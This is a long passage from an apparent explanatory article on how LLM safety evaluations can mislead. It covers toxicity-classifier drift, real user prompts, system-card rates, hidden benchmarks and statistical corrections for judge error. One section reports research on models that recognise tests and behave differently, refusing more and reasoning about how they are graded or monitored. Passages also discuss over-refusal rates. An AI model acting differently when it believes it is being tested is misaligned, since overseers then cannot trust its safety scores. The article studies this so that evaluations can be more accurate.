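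Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some of the harmful requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. The researchers therefore suggest testing models on the 41 requests for which the judges were most accurate, which raises average accuracy to 70%. Some of that improvement comes from using the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. Testing only on those requests could also leave out the subtler harms, for which safety tests are most needed.

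### A toxicity score that changed over time

Perspective API can change between two scorings of the same text. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used it to rescore the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, more than two years after Gehman and colleagues first scored them.

The number of toxic prompts had fallen 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676 (the paper gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts had lost the toxic label and 232 had gained it. The change was largest at the top of the scale. The dataset was built with 25,000 full sentences scoring above 0.75, but only 5,228 now scored that high.

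To see how this affected published results, the researchers rescored saved responses from HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 language models. HELM scored models as they were added, so those added at different times could have been scored by different versions of the classifier. Rescoring changed the share of toxic responses for 13 models and the rank of 24, though the least toxic models hardly moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its share of toxic responses fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had similar scores, so a small change in the classifier could move one past several others.

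Changes to Perspective API also affected comparisons between methods for reducing toxicity, because researchers publishing a new method often copy older methods' scores from earlier papers. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the responses from one method, UDDIA, only months after its publication. Its average worst-case toxicity over 25 responses to each prompt fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, although Perspective API had announced no change that would explain the drop. Comparing the new score with an older method's published score would make UDDIA look almost ten points better only because the classifier had changed.

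Many studies score new responses with the current classifier but keep the prompts' original labels, which creates another error. The "toxic" group then includes thousands of prompts that the current version scores as harmless, and these tend to draw less toxic responses. When the researchers rescored the prompts too, the models' measured toxicity rose, especially on the toxic prompts.

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the Perspective API toxicity classifier. They found 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. If developers use it for both, they can remove the text it scores as toxic and then give the model a good score for not writing such text. Any abuse the classifier misses stays in the training data and goes undetected in the test.

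They also point out that Perspective API scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. This wouldn't affect the short continuations in RealToxicityPrompts much, but the API could miss abuse near the end of a long chat response. Two models could then get different scores only because the abuse appears at different points in their responses.

Updating a toxicity classifier is reasonable, since slurs and coded language change. But Perspective API was updated without version numbers, which damaged research because researchers could make a fair comparison only by rescoring old responses. They will soon be unable to do that. The service is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw, the Google unit that operates it, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will keep the service active only until December 31 and won't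 offer direct help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to compare a new classifier with Perspective API on those texts, but they won't be able to get Perspective scores for responses that models write after the shutdown.

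## Evidence from deployed systems and real user prompts

Few of the prompts in the experiments so far came from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. Researchers, crowdworkers and language models wrote most of them, and the fragments in RealToxicityPrompts came from web pages. Scores on such prompts predict a product's behavior well only if its users send similar prompts.

### Prompts to a public chatbot

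In an early comparison, *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sampled the first messages that users sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. It labelled 7.10% of the 10,166 prompts in its final set as toxic. Jailbreaks made up 1.75% of the set.

Test sets usually contain far more toxic prompts than this. About 22% of RealToxicityPrompts carry a toxic label, and benchmarks like HarmBench consist of harmful requests. The mix affects which errors users meet most often. If 7.1% of prompts are toxic, a model that answers half of them harmfully fails on about 3.6% of its traffic, while a model that refuses 5% of the harmless prompts fails on about 4.6%. (The first kind of failure may of course be much worse.)

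Lin and colleagues then tested four existing classifiers on half of the prompts. They also trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on older toxicity datasets and, separately, on the other half of ToxicChat. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are toxic, and $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$ combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one score.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on jailbreaks |
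|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84.3% | 11.7% | 20.6 | 10.5% |
| Perspective API | 90.9% | 2.7% | 5.3 | 1.2% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 34.6 | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 11.6 | 60.5% |
| RoBERTa trained on RealToxicityPrompts | 36.9% | 67.5% | 47.7 | 37.7% |
| RoBERTa trained on ConvAbuse | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6 | 32.3% |
| RoBERTa trained on six older datasets | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7 | 5.1% |
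| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1 | 83.5% |

The two commercial services were usually right when they flagged a prompt, but they missed most of the toxic ones. HateBERT caught most of the toxic prompts, but only 6.3% of the prompts it flagged were toxic, so it did no better than flagging prompts at random. Of the six older datasets, ConvAbuse gave the best results. It contains abuse aimed at earlier conversational systems, so it is probably the closest to chatbot use. Combining all six gave worse results than ConvAbuse alone, especially on jailbreaks. More varied training data had helped the guard models of Feng and colleagues, but here it didn't make up for the lack of chatbot prompts.

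Perspective API failed partly because the threshold for flagging a prompt was too high. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, it caught 2.7% of toxic prompts. Lin and colleagues also used it to decide which prompts people needed to read, setting aside those that scored below about 0.04. In a trial, this lower threshold missed only one in 48 toxic prompts, so Perspective API could rank the prompts to some extent. But no threshold would have made it a good classifier. The lower one left 39% of the prompts for people to read, and fewer than a fifth of those would have been toxic.

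These real prompts may not be typical. The people who tried an anonymous demo in its first weeks may have been unusually keen to provoke it, and the demo's operators had warned them that their conversations might be published. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that data from ChatGPT or another large service would represent users better. Their study also tested classifiers, so it doesn't show how safely any chatbot responded.

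### Tests built from difficult conversations

Companies with large services can draw test prompts from their own traffic. They publish some of the results in system cards, the reports on testing and safeguards that accompany a model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results on Production Benchmarks, which are conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. OpenAI introduced these benchmarks because recent models scored so close to the maximum on its earlier tests that those tests could no longer show much progress.

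The main score is the share of conversations in which the model's response and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. By this measure, Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every category. OpenAI assesses over-refusal separately and plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones; Astra improved on both.

OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The difference can be large. Suppose 1% of conversations are difficult, and a model responds unsafely in 20% of those and in 0.05% of the rest. A test made only of difficult conversations would give an unsafe response rate of 20%, but users would see unsafe responses in about 0.25% of conversations. Someone who knew how common difficult conversations were, and how often the model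 failed in the others, could reweight the results to match real traffic.

Choosing cases that earlier models got wrong can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two equally safe models each fail in 1,000 of the same 100,000 conversations, with only 400 failures in common. If a developer builds a test from the older model's 1,000 failures, the older model scores zero and the newer one scores 60%. A test built from the newer model's failures would give the opposite result.

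The bias is smaller if the failures came from several earlier models, or if the older model handles some of those cases correctly on a second attempt. OpenAI notes a similar effect in its test of fixed jailbreaks. Automated attackers wrote those prompts to defeat past GPT models, so OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol to score lower than Astra.

### One model with and without its instructions

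Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, gives exact rates. Anthropic announced the model's successor, Fable 5.2, on November 9. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on single prompts across 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted a response as harmless if it didn't help with the requested harm. It also used harmless prompts on the same sensitive subjects to measure over-refusal.

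Anthropic ran each test in two settings. In the first, the model received only the prompt, as it might from an outside developer using Anthropic's programming interface (API). In the second, it also received a system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model on its consumer site, claude.ai. The table shows harmful response rates, calculated from the harmless rates.

| Model | Harmful, API | Harmful, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
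|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses about 11 times as often without the system prompt as with it, although its weights were the same. On the API, it had the highest harmful response rate of the four models, but on claude.ai it was almost level with the safest. A company that builds its own product on the model therefore can't assume that the claude.ai figure applies.

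Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API to prompts about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for an injection, then explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly and counted many responses like this as harmful, even when they discouraged drug use. A grader who gave more weight to reducing the risks of drug use might have accepted some of them.

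The API over-refusal rate is 0%, so it cannot show any improvement. A harder set of harmless prompts could still reveal differences. An earlier Anthropic system card included experimental sets of harder prompts, both harmful and harmless.

Scores were much lower in longer conversations. Another Claude model played the user, following a persona and tactics written by Anthropic's policy experts, and a conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1's responses to single risky prompts on the API were harmless 99.3% of the time, but only 60% of its long conversations passed, with a margin of error of 14 points. With the claude.ai system prompt, 94% of the long conversations passed.

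A long conversation gives a model more chances to fail. If a model had a 95% chance of responding appropriately at each of ten turns, independently, all ten responses would be appropriate only about 60% of the time. The two tests also have different standards, since a response can be harmless without being appropriate, so conversation length alone doesn't explain the difference in their results.

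Both companies ran these tests without some of the safeguards used with the deployed model. The published rates may therefore overstate the harm that reaches users, because safeguards can stop harmful responses. They can also block harmless requests. Anthropic released the earlier Fable 5 with safeguards that passed queries on some subjects to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimates that these safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

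Fable 5's over-refusal rate on claude.ai, by contrast, was 0.59%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts sessions and the other counts prompts, and some of the triggers were correct. But the over-refusal rate would not include a harmless question that was sent to the weaker model.

### Rates from different companies

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, reports automated safety scores as changes from the previous model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. For text, the change is 0.10 percentage points. A change of this size would hardly matter if the previous model gave harmful responses 10% of the time, but if the rate was 0.1%, it would either double the rate or reduce it to zero. Google DeepMind also says that it kept unjustified refusals low. Its *Model cards* page now lists a card for a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, last updated in October.

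The companies' rates can't be compared, even when they are similar. If one company's model gave harmful responses to 5% of difficult conversations from its traffic, and another's to 5% of clearly harmful single requests, the first model might well be much safer. The graders also apply different policies. A response that refuses to recommend a drug dose but explains how to inject more safely might fail Anthropic's test and pass another company's.

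Comparisons over time within one company have similar problems. OpenAI cautions against comparing scores across its system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Anthropic also updates its tests, and the new card includes revised scores for older models. Anthropic replaced its long-conversation test for influence operations (for example, using fake accounts or personas to spread propaganda) with one that covers less obvious requests and counts partial help as harmful. A lower score on the new test wouldn't necessarily mean that a model is less safe.

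### Hidden prompts and shared grades

A shared benchmark avoids many of these differences by giving every system the same kinds of prompts and the same judge. The industry consortium MLCommons runs one called AILuminate. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* page lists 12,000 public practice prompts, which developers can use to improve their systems, and 12,000 private prompts for the official test, for each language. A model trained to refuse the exact practice prompts would gain little on the official test unless the refusals carried over to new prompts. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* gives this as the reason for keeping the test prompts private.

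If the hidden and practice prompts cover the same hazards in a similar style, the hidden prompts will be close to in-distribution for a model trained on the practice set. A good official score then shows that the model learned more than the exact wording, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model handles requests in an unfamiliar style. The hidden prompts also don't necessarily resemble ordinary traffic, because MLCommons designed them to represent particular dangerous situations.

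A tuned group of safety classifiers identifies responses that violate AILuminate's standard. As MLCommons explains in *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, each system then receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, based on the share of its responses that violate the standard. Most grades are relative to the results of two openly available reference systems with no more than 15 billion parameters each. These references work much like the comparator in a win rate, so an unchanged system could receive a lower grade if MLCommons chose safer ones.

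SiliconANGLE (2024) reported in December 2024 that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a grade of Very Good in the first results, and GPT-4o received Good. Those grades are two years old and are weak evidence about the models that the same companies offer now. MLCommons has since published results in English and French, and is developing tests in Chinese and Hindi.

MLCommons has also released a draft jailbreak benchmark that uses AILuminate's hazard categories and grading to measure how much a system's safety declines when prompts include an attack. Because the benchmark applies the same standards to ordinary and altered prompts, the decline is easier to interpret than a difference between two unrelated benchmarks, though responses to the altered prompts may still be harder for the judge to classify.

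### Models that recognise a test

Even a test with a perfect sample of user prompts could give a misleading score if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. Researchers call such recognition "evaluation awareness". A reasoning model sometimes states it openly, for example by writing that a prompt looks like a safety benchmark. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reviews studies in which models that made such remarks refused more often and had inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often the model complied with harmful requests. Counting remarks will miss some cases because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

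*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) estimates how much a model's remark that it is being tested affects how often it refuses. The researchers took chains of reasoning containing such a remark and had the model continue from just after it and from a version cut off before it. In the main comparison, a remark about a safety test raised refusals by 3.94 percentage points. A remark about a capabilities test raised them by only 0.77 points, which was not statistically significant.

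The effect of the remark about a safety test is hard to isolate because the model mentioned testing again in 69% of the continuations where the remark had been deleted. Over all continuations, the refusal rate was about 74.6% with the remark and 73.5% without it.

The researchers got the 3.94-point estimate by comparing only continuations in which the model didn't go on to mention testing. They acknowledge that the groups with and without the original remark may differ in other ways. In the group with the remark, the model raises the subject and then moves on, while in the other group it never raises the subject at all. The smaller estimate probably understates the effect, while selection could bias the 3.94-point estimate in either direction.

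The effect on a whole benchmark also depends on how often such remarks occur. If a model recognised a safety test in a fifth of its responses, and this raised the refusal rate among those responses by 3.94 points, its overall refusal rate would rise by about 0.8 points. That is a small change for a model that refuses 75% of harmful prompts, but a large one relative to a reported failure rate below 1%.

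Developers have begun to report evaluation awareness too. OpenAI tracks a related behaviour it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. At Anthropic, an investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found such signs in 43% of its behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

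The audits covered a wide range of behaviour, so the 43% figure isn't a rate for harmful requests. It also doesn't mean that the test made Mythos behave better in 43% of cases. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Conversations from real traffic might be harder for a model to recognise as tests, which would be another reason to use them, but a developer would still need to compare the model's behaviour in the two settings.

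### Training data, outside access and a control group

Even when test prompts are realistic, outsiders can't tell how much they differ from a commercial model's training data. Anthropic, for example, describes Fable 5.1's training data only in general terms, as a private mixture of public web text, other datasets and synthetic data.

Developers can test their own models on prompts unlike the training data. In OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test, half the prompts came from an attacker that the company hadn't used to generate training data. Astra refused most of the attacks across the whole test. It also did better than earlier models against a separate group of attackers that OpenAI describes as very different from those used in training. These results are better evidence of transfer than a score on prompts of unknown origin, though the tests cover new attackers more than new kinds of harm.

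Outside researchers can't easily repeat the companies' own tests without the prompts. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself but also invited external testers, including Gray Swan, which used an automated attacker to seek cybersecurity information through chat. The attacker obtained useful answers to none of 100 harmful queries and two of 100 queries that could have either a harmful or a legitimate purpose. This is a useful independent check on cybersecurity, but Gray Swan was looking for weaknesses, so its results don't show how often ordinary users get harmful responses.

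The cards also compare each model mainly with earlier models, which differ in pretraining, size and safety tuning all at once. If a new model is safer than the last, the safety tuning may have improved or the model may understand requests better. A control would be the same model without the safety tuning. Anthropic has something close to this, a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and used one in its test of influence campaigns, but the published rates for harmful requests cover only released models. Running the helpful-only version on the same prompts would show how much of the 94.67% harmless rate came from safety training, and comparing the difference across policy areas would show where that training had the least effect.

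## How to report robustness under distribution shift

Suppose a safety-tuned model gives harmful responses to 12% of unfamiliar prompts. The tuning may have transferred poorly, but it is also possible that the prompts were harder even for the untuned model, that the test contained more of the harms the model handles badly, or that the judge made mistakes. A developer can separate these explanations with a few extra measurements and simple arithmetic.

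Official guidance helps with only part of this. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), tells evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It also tells them to check that a test has enough items to detect the differences they care about. But it doesn't cover refusal tests, measures of how models tend to behave, or the interpretation of results. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that it was seeking comments on a draft guide that does include analysis and reporting. That draft is about automated benchmarks in general, so a developer still has to adapt it to distribution shift.

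### Name the training data and measure the shift

PKU-SafeRLHF comes in several sizes, so a dataset's name alone doesn't identify the training data. A developer should also report the version, the number of comparisons left after filtering, who or what wrote the responses, and any safety training the starting model already had.

The next step is to measure how much the test prompts differ from the training prompts. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a simple way to do this. You label every training prompt 0 and every test prompt 1, shuffle them, and split them into two parts. You then train a classifier on one part to predict the labels and test it on the other. If the training and test prompts came from the same source, the classifier can do no better than chance.

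The usual measure of its success is the AUC (area under the curve). As *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) explains, this equals the probability that the classifier ranks a random pair correctly, which here means giving the test prompt a higher score than the training prompt. Suppose three training prompts score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two test prompts score 0.5 and 0.9. The test prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

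Accuracy is harder to interpret than AUC because it depends on the relative sizes of the training and test sets. With 9,500 training prompts and 500 test prompts, a classifier that labels everything as training data is 95% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) prefers AUC partly because it doesn't require sets of equal size.

It helps to run the same classifier on two random samples of the training prompts, which should give an AUC near 0.5. Kumar and colleagues got 0.503 for data from the same distribution. All copies of a prompt need to go into the same part of the split, because otherwise the classifier can memorise a prompt that appears in many comparisons and get an AUC that is too high.

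A low AUC doesn't prove that the sets are alike. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) points out that any one classifier gives only a lower bound on how well the best possible classifier could separate them. Even the best classifier can have a low AUC when the shift matters. If 2% of test prompts concern a completely new harm and the rest come from the same source as the training data, a perfect classifier ranks all pairs involving the new prompts correctly and half of the others, so its AUC is $0.02\times1+0.98\times0.5=0.51$.

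A high AUC can also reflect a trivial difference between the training and test prompts. If every test prompt ended with a full stop and no training prompt did, the AUC would be 1 even if both sets contained the same requests. Someone should therefore read the prompts with the most extreme classifier scores.

Test prompts can differ from real use as well as from the training data. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared the wording of benchmark prompts with ordinary user traffic. On one scale, the average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts but 0.057 between benchmark prompts and the traffic. Finding no harm on such a benchmark supports a claim about deployment only with a further assumption linking the two. The benchmark might still resemble real attacks, but the paper couldn't check this for lack of a known large public collection of them.

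### Test the untuned model too

The untuned and tuned models should both answer both sets of prompts, with the same judge and sampling settings. If $S$ is the safety rate, the base-corrected gap is the tuned model's gap minus the untuned model's:

$$\Delta=(S^{\text{tuned}}_{\text{in}}-S^{\text{tuned}}_{\text{out}})-(S^{\text{untuned}}_{\text{in}}-S^{\text{untuned}}_{\text{out}})$$

Here "in" means training-like prompts and "out" means shifted ones. Equivalently, $\Delta$ is the improvement on training-like prompts minus the improvement on shifted prompts. For the OLMo model that Karouzos and colleagues trained with DPO on cybercrime, $\Delta$ is $-2.9-(-12.3)=9.4$ points, although the tuned model's own gap looked like perfect transfer.

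Subtraction can mislead when the untuned model's rate of harmful responses differs greatly between the two sets of prompts. Suppose tuning cuts harmful responses from 40% to 4% on training-like prompts and from 10% to 1% on shifted ones. The improvements are 36 and 9 percentage points, so the base-corrected gap is 27 points. But tuning removed 90% of the harmful responses in both cases, and a rate of 10% cannot fall by 36 points. Publishing all four rates lets readers calculate both the gap and the proportional reductions.

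*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) suggests another way to present a change. It tested models inside scaffolds, which are programs that organise calls to a model, and reported one additional benchmark failure for every 14 cases run through a scaffold. This "number needed to harm" is one divided by the increase in the failure rate, so 14 corresponds to an increase of about seven percentage points. The figure is easy to understand, but it is the same whether failures rise from 1% to 8% or from 40% to 47%, so readers also need the original rates.

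### Separate the harms from their mix

An overall harmful response rate is a weighted average:

$$H=\sum_k w_k h_k$$

where $h_k$ is the rate for harm category $k$ and $w_k$ is that category's share of the prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 2% of prompts about common harms and 20% of prompts about rare ones. With the mix in Kumar and colleagues' training data, 86% common and 14% rare, the average is $0.86\times2+0.14\times20=4.5\%$. With the 61% and 39% in their test data, it is 9.0%. The overall rate doubles even though the model is no worse at either kind of harm.

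A developer should publish the rate and the number of prompts for each category, then recalculate the result on the shifted prompts using the training data's mix of categories. Any remaining difference must come from changes within categories.

The same formula can estimate how much harm users would encounter. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes weighting failure rates by how often each kind of request occurs in the real world. Reweighting can reverse the ranking of models, although the paper describes it as preserving the ranking. For example, a second model with failure rates of 6% and 10% would do worse than the first model on the training mix (6.6% against 4.5%) but better on the test mix (7.6% against 9.0%). Weighting can't help with a category that has no test prompts, because its failure rate is unknown.

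A report should also list the worst category separately, because a good average can hide it. But the worst of many small categories will often look bad by chance. If a model's true rate is 4% in each of 16 categories, and each category has 50 prompts, there is about a 55% chance that at least one category will show a rate of 10% or more. A developer can check for this by testing the worst category again on new prompts.

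### Correct for the judge's errors

Let $h$ be the true harmful response rate and $p$ the share of responses that the judge flags. The judge's sensitivity, $s$, is the share of harmful responses it catches, and its specificity, $c$, is the share of harmless responses it clears. Flagged responses are either harmful ones that the judge caught or harmless ones that it failed to clear, so

$$p=s\,h+(1-c)(1-h)=(s+c-1)\,h+(1-c)$$

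Solving for the true rate gives

$$h=\frac{p+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

A judge flags 10% of responses and clears 97% of harmless ones. If it catches 90% of harmful responses, the true harmful rate is $0.07/0.87$, or about 8%, so the observed rate is too high. If it catches only 60%, the true rate is $0.07/0.57$, or about 12%, so the observed rate is too low.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges, including those used to estimate win rates. In their test, GPT-4.1-mini judged pairs of chatbot responses that humans had also voted on, and the correction reduced the error in all six models' win rates. However, the confidence intervals were wide, spanning 18 to 27 points.

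#### When the correction fails

The formula needs $s+c$ to be greater than 1. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition as a requirement that the judge flag harmful responses more often than harmless ones. If it flags both equally often, the denominator is zero and the verdicts contain no information. If the sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in $s$ and $c$ cause large errors in the result.

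The estimate can also be negative. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses should flag about 3% of all responses even if none are harmful. If it flags only 2% in one test, the formula gives a rate of about −1%. Evaluators normally report this as zero, but it means that the judge is too inaccurate to measure such a low rate.

Shift causes a more serious problem because a judge's error rates can change with the responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction still works when the proportion of harmful responses differs between the labelled set and the test. This is an advantage over multiplying attack success rates by the judge's precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, precision is about 72% when 8% of responses are harmful but only 23% when 1% are, so precision measured on one model doesn't apply to a safer one.

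However, the proof by Lee, Zeng and colleagues assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. HarmBench's classifier missed three times as many harmful responses when Eiras and colleagues rewrote them as stories, so a developer can't rely on that assumption.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing one correction between two models can make the comparison between them less accurate. In one test, Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower, and a shared correction put it 33.0 points lower, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with $s+c-1$ at only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

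Correcting each model separately with the same formula gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is useless. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, a method that starts from the human labels for a sample of the model's responses:

$$\hat h=\bar h_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\,(p_{\text{test}}-p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{labelled}}$ is the rate based on human labels, and the two values of $p$ are the judge's rates on the whole test and on the labelled sample. If the judge is poor, the weight $\lambda$ falls towards zero, leaving only the human labels. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

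Fiedler advises reporting the judge's sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and $s+c-1$ for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when these look bad. Good values don't guarantee an accurate comparison. On maths questions, the two models were almost equal and the judge's error rates didn't clearly differ between them, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

#### Which responses people should label

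Lee, Zeng and colleagues criticise methods like PPI++ because they can be biased when the labelled sample has a different proportion of harmful responses. A random sample of the same model's responses to the same test prompts is the safest choice for either method, because it avoids this problem and doesn't require borrowing error rates from another model.

If only 2% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 200 will contain about four harmful ones, which is too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity. People can instead read every response the judge flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the judge flags 30 of 1,000 responses, and people agree that 22 are harmful. They then read 200 of the other 970 and find two more. The estimated total is $22+2\times970/200$, or about 32 harmful responses, so the rate is 3.2%.

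It is sometimes better to measure the rate of harmful responses from human labels alone, without a judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues compared this with using the same number of labels to correct a judge. By their formula, if the judge is 95% accurate on both harmful and harmless responses, human labels alone give a less noisy estimate whenever the true rate is below about 6%, as it is for many safety-tuned models.

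### Give the uncertainty

For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. A win rate of 55% on 500 prompts has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the interval runs from 50.6% to 59.4% and only just excludes a tie at 50%.

This formula fails when a test finds no harmful responses, because it gives an uncertainty of zero. It is better to calculate how high the true rate could be before that result became unlikely. If the true rate is $h$, the chance of no harmful response in 300 prompts is $(1-h)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $h$ is about 1%, so the test can't rule out rates just below that. Claiming a rate below 0.1% would require about 3,000 prompts with no harmful response.

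Correcting for the judge adds uncertainty. In the notation used above, Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected rate is

$$\frac{1}{(s+c-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-h)^2\,c(1-c)}{m_0}+\frac{h^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people labelled. Take the judge that flags 10% of 1,000 responses, with a sensitivity of 90% measured on 50 harmful responses and a specificity of 97% measured on 150 harmless ones. The raw rate is 10% plus or minus 1.9 points, but the corrected rate is 8% plus or minus 3.7. The largest contribution comes from the uncertain specificity, so labelling more harmless responses would help most.

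#### Paired tests

When two models answer the same prompts, a developer can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose two models give harmful responses to 50 and 35 of the same 500 prompts. Treating the results as separate samples gives a difference of 3.0 percentage points, plus or minus 3.5, which could be due to chance. But if 30 prompts drew harmful responses from both models, 20 from only the first and five from only the second, then only the 25 prompts on which the models differed help determine which is better. Using the paired differences reduces the margin of error to 1.9 points, so the interval excludes zero.

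McNemar's test, which Gugg and colleagues used for their summarisation experiment, measures how likely an uneven split is to occur by chance. A split as uneven as 20 to five rarely would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using paired differences whenever possible, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this to three or more models, with a single test of whether any of them differ.

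Evaluators can pair the tuned and untuned models' results by prompt on the same test set. Pairing results between training-like and shifted prompts usually requires each shifted prompt to be an altered version of a training-like one. If the two sets are unrelated, the variance of the base-corrected gap is the sum of the variances of the two improvements.

#### Prompts that aren't independent

A set of 500 prompts might contain only 50 different requests, each written in ten languages. If the model treats all ten versions alike, the test has only 50 independent prompts. For clusters of $m$ prompts whose results correlate at $\rho$ within each cluster, the standard error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.3, and the margin of error on the 55% win rate grows from 4.4 to about 10 points.

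Miller compared clustered standard errors with ordinary ones on three benchmarks. The clustered errors were 1.9 times as large on a set of translated maths questions and three times as large on a reading test with many questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. It handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions, so all versions of a question stay together.

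The same approach can include judge error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. It drew 82 papers at random with replacement, drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and applied the correction. It repeated this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

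Sampling several responses to each prompt also reduces noise, but only the part that comes from randomness in the model's responses. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly distributed, a second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third, and extra answers can cut it by at most two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour that the test is meant to measure.

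#### What the interval covers

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty interval is wider for the population, because a different sample of questions might have been easier or harder. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not on the population. Neither interval covers questions of a different kind, so a narrow interval on prompts like the training data doesn't show that the result will hold under distribution shift.

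A claim about a training method also requires several training runs with different random seeds, which Kumar and colleagues provided. Suppose three runs produce harmful response rates of 8%, 10% and 15%. The average is 11%, but with three runs the 95% interval extends about nine percentage points either way. Testing each model on more prompts would not remove the differences between runs. A claim about one finished model doesn't require other seeds, but the developers should still disclose how many runs and hyperparameter settings they chose the model from.

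### Report over-refusal and the comparator

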